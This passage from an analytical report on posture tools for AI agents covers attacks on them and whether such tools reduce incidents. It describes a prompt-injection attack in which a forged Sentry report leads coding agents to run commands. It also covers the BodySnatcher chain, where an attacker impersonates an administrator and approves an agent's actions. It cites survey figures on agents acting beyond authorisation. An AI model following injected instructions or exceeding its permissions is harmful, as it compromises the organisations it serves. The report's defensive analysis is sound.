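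Requiring approval for commands is a weaker fix than it sounds. The developer has just asked for a repair, and the agent proposes a diagnostic command that seems to come from Sentry, so many people would approve it.

A company can stop an agent that reads Sentry from running downloaded programs, or run it in a sandbox with no passwords inside, and both choices are visible before the agent runs. Tenet argues instead that the flaw belongs to the models and that only a check while the agent runs can catch it, and no setting does make a model reliably ignore the false report. Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible", but added a filter for a particular piece of text.

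A second attack, which SecurityWeek covered in August 2026, has a longer path. The false report goes first to Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, which adopts the fake repair and passes it to the coding agent. The customer's settings could show that the coding agent accepts repairs from Seer. To find the path, a tool would also need data showing that Seer bases its repairs on reports that strangers can write.

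### BodySnatcher: a link that customers couldn't inspect

ServiceNow sells software for IT support and other internal company services. The software includes a chatbot called Virtual Agent and a newer set of AI agents. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported that a stranger who knew an administrator's email address could use the chatbot and the agents to take over a company's ServiceNow system.

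Costello also needed a secret that programs present when they connect to the chatbot. ServiceNow had given every customer the same one. The attack then combined several features:

| Step | What allowed it | Could the customer see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's program connects to the chatbot | The shared secret | The connection, yes, but not that other customers had the same secret |
| ServiceNow treats the attacker as the administrator | It matched people to accounts by email address, with no second login check | Yes |
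| The chatbot starts a powerful agent | An internal workflow that could run any active agent | No, ServiceNow blocked customers from opening it in the usual editor |
| The agent creates an account and makes it an administrator | A tool that could add records to any table | Yes |

The agent was one of ServiceNow's own examples and had the same ID at every customer. Before the attack became known, people generally believed an agent could run outside testing only after somebody had deployed it to a suitable chat channel. A graph built on that belief would have had no link from the chatbot to an undeployed agent. Costello found the link by reading code and extracting hidden values with an administrator's tools, which is vulnerability research, well beyond a posture scan.

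The approval rule would also have misled a posture tool. The agent's record-creating tool was set to "Supervised", so it asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the conversation where the attacker was posing as the administrator. Costello couldn't see the question but waited 8 to 10 seconds and sent "Please proceed". A posture tool needs to check who gives the approval, because one that counted any approval as protection would have ruled out a working attack path.

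Even so, a rule about one setting could have helped. AppOmni says the attack chain would have broken if ServiceNow had required a second login check when it linked people to accounts. A scanner could have flagged the missing check without any information about the agents, but it might not have ranked the problem highly. The hidden workflow made the shared secret and the weak matching dangerous. By Costello's account, they were a fairly small risk on their own and allowed little more than sending support staff a message under a false name.

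A customer who repairs this by changing the linking field to require a second check must also make sure that a separate script performs that check. A rule that reads only the field would mark the problem as solved even if the script didn't perform the check.

Another ordinary rule, switching off unused agents, might have removed the last step. The attack could run only active agents, and companies that followed this rule would probably have disabled the example agent. ServiceNow lists agents that have been idle for 90 days, and Microsoft's rules for Copilot Studio include a similar check.

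ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after the report by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known attacks using it. AppOmni sells posture management for ServiceNow, so it has a reason to emphasise the settings, but the path it describes depended on code that customers were not supposed to read.

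### OpenClaw: the door left open

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can connect to a user's email, calendar and other services. Its gateway program normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many people made it reachable from the internet.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 reachable copies of OpenClaw on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week before. SecurityScorecard's count passed 135,000 in February, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). The CyberDesserts blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a search of Censys data that found 63,070 on 31 March. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a figure of about 500,000 for the same period. The organisations search in different ways, so comparing their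 counts doesn't reliably show the trend.

None of these figures counts victims, or even agents that a stranger could control. Censys notes that most of the copies it found required a token. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies to earlier breach activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, but that link doesn't establish that OpenClaw caused the breaches.

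MITRE (2026), an investigation by the US research organisation, describes how a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet. The researcher read stored credentials for connected services in the configuration file, then used the chat page to make the agent run its skills, and gained full control of the container (the isolated environment OpenClaw was running in).

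This is the clearest success for a checklist. An agent that accepts connections from anywhere without asking for a login is a fault whatever else it's connected to. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* describes a built-in scanner with this rule, and with other rules that check both who can reach the agent and what its tools can do. A graph could list the accounts behind the open gateway, which would help the owner decide which passwords to change, but the owner doesn't need that list to know that the gateway should be closed.

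OpenClaw's settings don't always show whether outsiders can reach it. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that inside a container the gateway accepts connections from any address by default, so whether outsiders can reach it depends on the container's settings and the network. Opening a port with Docker, a common program for running containers, can also bypass firewall rules the owner is relying on. A scan from the internet shows directly whether the gateway is reachable. It can also find a copy that an employee runs on a personal cloud account, though the company may not recognise that copy as its own. The current version won't start with an open gateway and no login, which is better than reporting the fault later.

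Closing the gateway to outside connections doesn't block every attack. MITRE also describes one that starts when a user clicks a malicious link. The web page connects to the local gateway, changes the agent's configuration to turn off confirmations, and runs commands on the user's machine. An OpenClaw installation that accepted connections only from its own machine would have passed the exposure rule, and a scan before the attack would have found confirmations switched on. OpenClaw's developers had to fix the flaw as a software vulnerability.

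*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw security problems by type. Access problems, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3% of the classified weaknesses, exposure 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. So a scanner that ignored injection would still have had plenty to find. However, some of the access problems were flaws in the software, and people may report more obvious faults more often.

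### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of case and number affected | Attacker's starting point | What the customer's settings didn't show | Would a checklist rule have been enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | Actual attack; over 700 organisations potentially affected | Stolen tokens | How someone could take tokens from Salesloft | To flag the access, yes |
| ForcedLeak | Demonstration; number unknown | A public web form | That a trusted domain had expired | Yes, if it checked domain registrations |
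| Sentry | Demonstration; agents at over 100 organisations ran the test code | A public key | That strangers can write the reports | Yes, with two conditions and a fact about Sentry |
| BodySnatcher | Demonstration; no known attacks | An email address and a shared secret | The workflow that could start any active agent | To flag the weak login, yes, but it looked minor |
| OpenClaw | Exposure count; from about 21,000 to about 500,000 copies, depending on date and method | An internet connection | Whether the network let outsiders in | Yes, for an open gateway with no login |

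The last column overstates how well the tools would have done, because hindsight makes it easy to pick the right rule. Anyone can propose checking for expired domains after reading about ForcedLeak. A security team in July 2025 also didn't know which path would matter. If a company had 60 applications connected to Salesforce, a tool might have given it 60 similar warnings, with no reason to investigate the one about Drift first.

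All five cases are also included because somebody found a way in. Many other companies had a similar path that a tool would have reported, but nobody ever used the path, so there is no write-up. We therefore can't tell from cases like these how many warnings a team would have had to work through to reach the one that mattered.

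## Do posture tools reduce incidents?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incident rates at companies with and without a posture tool for AI agents. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of older security measures, insurance figures, and surveys that security vendors ran or paid for. It gives some reason to think that closing exposures prevents incidents, but little indication of how many, and no indication of whether path analysis prevents more incidents than a checklist.

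### Findings, repairs and incidents

Suppose the online shop buys a tool that reports 40 findings, and the staff fix 30 of them. A second scan would confirm the repairs. But to count the incidents avoided, the shop would need to know how many it would have had that year without the tool, which it can't observe.

These numbers can easily change independently. If the support agent's route to the orders is among the ten remaining findings, an attack through a stranger's email will work as well as it did before. If the shop switches off half the tool's rules, the number of findings will fall, but nothing else will change. Even Heat-ray reported how many routes were closed, not how many break-ins occurred.

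Attackers also ignore most of what a scanner finds. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) cites an estimate that attackers exploit only about 5% of software vulnerabilities. If a team fixed vulnerabilities at random, about 19 in 20 repairs would address faults that attackers would never have exploited. There seems to be no comparable figure for agents' settings.

### Permissions and reported incidents

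The closest evidence to a comparison for agents is survey data on permissions. For Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), a research firm interviewed 205 people responsible for infrastructure security by telephone. Among companies whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% had confirmed or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those where access matched the task.

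The survey report doesn't give the size of either group, but 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same job would get. If those companies form the group with too much access, the other group has about 60 companies, and about ten of them reported an incident. With groups of that size, chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Each respondent judged both the company's permissions and its incidents, and someone who has just dealt with an AI incident has good reason to conclude that the system had too much access. Companies that grant more access probably also use AI for more work, so more can go wrong. The incident rate was also 72% at companies that were confident in their AI deployment and 33% at the rest. Teleport, which sells software for limiting access, does not settle on a cause for that gap, yet it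 uses the same kind of comparison to call limiting access the step with the highest return.

VentureBeat's July 2026 survey, reposted as *The agent security gap*, found a similar pattern with smaller numbers. Of 74 organisations where agents shared credentials, 47 (64%) had an incident or a near-miss in the past year, compared with 9 of 22 (41%) where every agent had its own limited identity. But with only 22 organisations in the second group, the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

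If either association is causal, it supports the repair. A posture tool can report a shared credential, but somebody still has to replace it.

### What companies call an incident

Surveys suggest that incidents with AI agents are common. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* covers a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, nearly two-thirds of whom reported an incident within a year. The proportion was nearly half in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which draws on a separate survey, and also nearly half in DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The companies that commissioned or published these surveys (Token Security, Zenity and Gravitee) sell products for controlling agents.

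Many of these incidents may not involve an attacker. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a Salt Labs survey in which 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected an action by an agent that nobody intended, expected or authorised. This would include an agent deleting the wrong file by itself. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a lower figure, 29%, for actions with a measurable impact.

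The surveys also report very different rates of harm, which is a reason to use them cautiously. In the survey of 418 people, every organisation with an incident reported some material effect on the business. In an Israeli government survey of ordinary cyber attacks, only about one in ten firms that had to handle an attack reported any harm. Agents may be much more destructive, but differences in how the questions were asked seem a likelier explanation.

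Official figures also depend on the definition of an incident. The UK technology department (DSIT) reports in its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) that 43% of businesses identified a breach or attack in a year. The insurer At-Bay reported a claims frequency of 0.12% in a study of email systems. The populations differ, but most of that gap must arise because DSIT counts every attack a business noticed, while At-Bay counts only insured losses.

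Companies with better monitoring will also notice more incidents. Only 12.5% of Salt Labs' respondents could consistently trace what an agent had done from the first instruction to the result. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% of organisations in another survey claimed to have visibility of their agents, but only 49% could audit every action. Suppose a posture tool halves the share of companies that have an incident each year, from 4% to 2%. If the companies that buy it notice all their incidents and the others notice half, both groups will report 2%, and the tool will appear to have no effect.

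### Attack surface and patching

Better evidence exists for older kinds of security. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 statistical results from 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that relate security measures at real organisations to outcomes such as insurance claims and infected computers. The studies measured very different things, so Woods and Seymour looked for security measures that repeatedly ranked near the top instead of averaging the results. Attack surface management came first and speed of patching second.

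An organisation's attack surface is roughly everything an attacker could reach and try to use. Managing it includes closing network ports, switching off risky services and simplifying systems. The evidence comes from sources including the insurance broker Marsh, the insurer Coalition, IBM and academic researchers.

| Researchers | Security measure | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marsh | Uses "hardening techniques", by its own account | Insurance claims | 5.58 times less likely |
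| Marsh | Manages privileged accounts, by its own account | Insurance claims | 2.92 times less likely |
| Nagle and colleagues | Open ports on large companies' networks | Signs of compromise | More ports, more signs |
| IBM | Complexity of systems | Cost of a breach | Largest increase of the factors tested |
| Coalition | Software its maker no longer supports | Insurance claims | 3.69 times more likely |
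| Coalition | At least one unrepaired critical vulnerability | Insurance claims | 33% more likely |

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Marsh tested one measure at a time, so if a company hardens its systems and also does everything else well, its whole advantage is credited to hardening. Attack surface also partly reflects a company's size. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3% more. A hosting company can't halve its domains to become safer without losing customers.

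Woods and Seymour both have links to Coalition, though the article's disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest. Coalition's data matter most for the results on unsupported software, email servers and particular brands of remote-access equipment. Attack surface ranks first because of evidence from Marsh, IBM and the academic studies, so it would still rank first without Coalition's data.

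How well these results apply to agents depends on the fault. An OpenClaw gateway that accepts connections from the whole internet is much like an open port, and closing it should help for the same reasons. The result for privileged accounts is the closest match for an agent that runs on its builder's login. But that result comes from Marsh's questionnaire, and IBM ranked identity management only twelfth for reducing the cost of a breach. None of the results in the review cover prompt injection or attack graphs. Most of the studies scanned networks from outside, which wouldn't show an agent's tools or whose login those tools use.

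Woods and Seymour also found little evidence for buying any particular security product. Configuration and maintenance predicted fewer incidents, and how well an organisation carried out a measure mattered more than whether it had adopted it. A posture tool finds configuration problems, so the review supports fixing those problems more than it supports buying the tool.

A security measure can have a smaller effect across a company than on a single account. A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, cut the risk of an account's compromise by 99%. But among the eleven measures that Marsh tested across organisations, it had the weakest association with fewer claims. Patchy adoption or more capable attackers could explain the difference. Similarly, giving one agent a login with fewer permissions may protect that agent well but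 barely change the company's risk if 50 others still use the logins of the people who built them.

### Cyber Essentials

The nearest large-scale test of a simple checklist is Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for meeting a short list of basic security requirements. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification.

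*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister's speech, presents this as proof that the scheme works. It may be, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many claims it is based on or how similar the two groups were. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The few that volunteer for one are probably more careful in other ways too. Organisations that got a policy free with their certificate might also forget to claim on it, while those that buy cyber insurance separately may do so because they expect trouble.

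The UK government repeated the figure in February 2026 as "92% fewer insurance claims". If that compares the total number of claims, it would not be evidence of a benefit, because such a small group would make far fewer claims than everyone else anyway.

On the day of the minister's speech, the government also published an independent assessment, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which relies on users' opinions of the scheme. CyberSmart, which sells certification, highlights in its *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) that 80% of respondents agreed certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. The evaluation's evidence on insurance is an earlier NCSC figure of 80% fewer claims, so it doesn't test the insurance result independently.

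Another study tested the scheme's controls on four invented companies. The researchers drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random, found that 137 affected the companies, and judged that the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. Woods and Seymour expect the real effect to be much smaller, because the study assumed companies install patches promptly and because attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. The study only estimated how many exposures the controls would close. A posture vendor could produce a similarly high figure for agents by listing known misconfigurations and checking how many its rules cover.

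### Why attacked companies have more security

Companies tend to buy more security after an attack, so well-protected companies may report more incidents in surveys than others do, even if the protection works.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compares 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 that hadn't, each matched by size and industry. In 2018, the attacked group had products covering an average of 1.54 of five standard security functions, compared with 1.51 for the other group. By 2022, the averages had risen to 2.42 and 1.93. The attacked group's increase was larger by about 0.46 of a function, which seems to be a response to the attacks. A survey in 2022 alone would have shown only that the attacked organisations had more security.

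Because agent posture tools are new, it matters a lot whether a company bought its tool before or after an incident. A company that has an incident in February and buys a tool in March will report both in a December survey, even though the incident came first.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues found a way around the problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using the Israeli government survey. The survey was compulsory, and 2,020 of 2,500 firms answered. It asked firms which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents.

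Israel's cyber agency issued a security directive in June 2017, about two years before the period the survey covered. Gandal and colleagues compared firms that had fully implemented it with firms that knew about it but hadn't. They used firms' answers about the directive as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes the number of precautions but is otherwise unrelated to recent incidents.

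| | Fully implemented the directive | Implemented it partly or not at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of precautions | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Firms with an incident | 42% | 49% |

A crude version of the method assumes that the 1.1 extra precautions account for the whole 7-point difference in incidents, which works out to about 6 points per precaution. The full analysis also adjusts for size, industry and internet use, and gives a similar result. For large firms that use cloud services, going from 13 precautions to 18 lowers the chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, a little under 5 points per precaution. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic precautions lowers the chance from 80% to 42%.

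This is the strongest evidence here that ordinary precautions prevent incidents, but it rests on an assumption that nobody can fully check. Firms that carried out the directive may be more careful in ways that the 20 questions don't cover, and the method would attribute the effects of that care to the precautions. The incidents counted also include failed attempts. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual precautions, so the result can't show what a scanner or any other single product contributes.

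### Gartner's forecast

In 2022 the research firm Gartner predicted that organisations using continuous threat exposure management to set their security priorities would be three times less likely to suffer a breach by 2026. In this approach, organisations repeatedly find exposures, rank them, test whether they are exploitable and fix them. Posture tools and path analysis can do part of this work, so vendors have good reason to quote the forecast.

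Vectra AI's *CTEM (continuous threat exposure management) explained* (2026) describes Gartner's prediction about CTEM as a planning assumption meant to help security leaders justify spending, with no criteria for measuring whether it came true. Vectra AI also reports that, as of March 2026, no independent study had compared breach rates at organisations with and without a CTEM programme.

Vectra AI, which sells attack detection, still calls the forecast "directionally supported". It cites a survey of 128 security professionals in which organisations with a working programme had 50% better visibility of their attack surface and were 23 percentage points more likely to have adopted other security products. Neither figure is a breach rate. Only 16% of respondents, about 20 people, had a working programme, which is far too few to detect even a threefold difference in something as rare as a breach.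 Hajizada and colleagues would also expect organisations that had recently suffered an attack to have more security products.

Forrester, another research firm, reports a 90% reduction in breaches, but Vectra AI itself advises caution because a vendor commissioned the study. In a newer forecast, Gartner predicts 50% fewer successful attacks by 2028 for organisations that combine exposure management with a strong effort to fix the problems found. This forecast would be easier to test than the old one if somebody defined "successful attack" and started counting now.

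### How many companies a study would need

Serious incidents are rare in any one company, so a study needs a lot of companies. Suppose 4% of companies without a posture tool have a serious agent incident each year, and the tool cuts this to 2%. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of companies needed in each group is then approximately

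n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 4% and 2%, this is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140. The study would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other.

| Yearly rate without the tool | Yearly rate with it | Companies needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
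| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.12% | 0.06% | 39,000 |

Loose definitions are tempting because they let a survey use fewer companies. In the top row, where an incident is anything unexpected that an agent did, 160 companies are enough, but the result may have little to do with attacks. The bottom row starts from At-Bay's claims frequency.

A study would need even more companies if the data don't separate incidents involving agents from other incidents. Suppose the 4% covers every kind of cyber incident and a quarter of them involve agents. A tool that halves agent incidents would then lower the overall rate only from 4% to 3.5%, and a study would need about 22,700 companies in each group to detect the difference.

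Following companies for longer reduces the number needed. Over three years, annual rates of 4% and 2% add up to roughly 11.5% and 5.9%, so about 390 companies in each group would be enough. But in that time the agents, models and tools would all change, and many companies without a tool would buy one.

By the same arithmetic, a vendor's good record is weak evidence that its tool works. If the tool does nothing and 4% of customers have a serious incident each year, a vendor with 30 customers still has a 29% chance of a year with none.

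### Studies that could work

An insurer or a vendor could test whether posture tools reduce incidents by offering one to 2,400 companies, randomly choosing half to get it this January and giving it to the rest next January. Companies would be easier to recruit because they would all get the tool eventually. Random assignment would also keep the comparison from being skewed by careful or recently attacked companies choosing to buy the tool. Both halves would need the same monitoring from the start, because otherwise the companies with the tool might notice more incidents without having more.

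The researchers should compare the two halves as originally divided, including companies that didn't act on the findings. Excluding companies that ignored the tool would reintroduce self-selection, because the companies that remained would tend to be the more careful ones. But if only half the companies with the tool make the repairs, and the repairs halve their incidents, the group's rate falls only from 4% to 3%. Detecting that difference would take far more than 2,400 companies.

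Insurers are well placed to study posture tools without running a special trial. They know how many policyholders they have and which ones claimed, and a claim usually involves a real loss. To study agents, they would also have to record whether an agent was involved, whose permissions it used, and when the company installed a posture tool. An insurer doesn't need decades of history for this. Woods and Seymour point out that Coalition and At-Bay produced useful evidence when both were less than eight years old. An insurer could also offer a discount on a posture tool to randomly chosen policyholders. The discount would serve the same purpose as the Israeli directive, with less doubt about why some companies took it up.

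Public incident reports could help answer this question if they covered agents. In 2024 the US Office of the National Cyber Director told government auditors that cybersecurity in general had no outcome measures. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* recommends that existing reporting rules require consistent figures on harm and that one federal body collect and publish them. Incident reports would still leave out companies that had no incidents, so researchers would need a second source showing which companies use which tools.

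Test attacks would give an answer sooner. Outside testers could send the same hostile but harmless messages to agents at companies with and without a tool, and count how often an agent reveals a planted fake record. If the rate was 40% without a tool and 20% with one, about 80 independent agents in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Agents at one company tend to share settings, so the real number is higher. With ten agents from each company and a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which gives about 225 agents from 22 or 23 companies in each group. One vendor could organise a test of that size. The messages would have to stay secret, because a company that knew them could block only those messages.

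The same method could test path analysis separately. Every company would get the same scanner and the same number of days to make repairs. Half would see the findings ranked by severity, and the other half by attack path. If path analysis helps companies choose better repairs, fewer of the test attacks should work against the second group.
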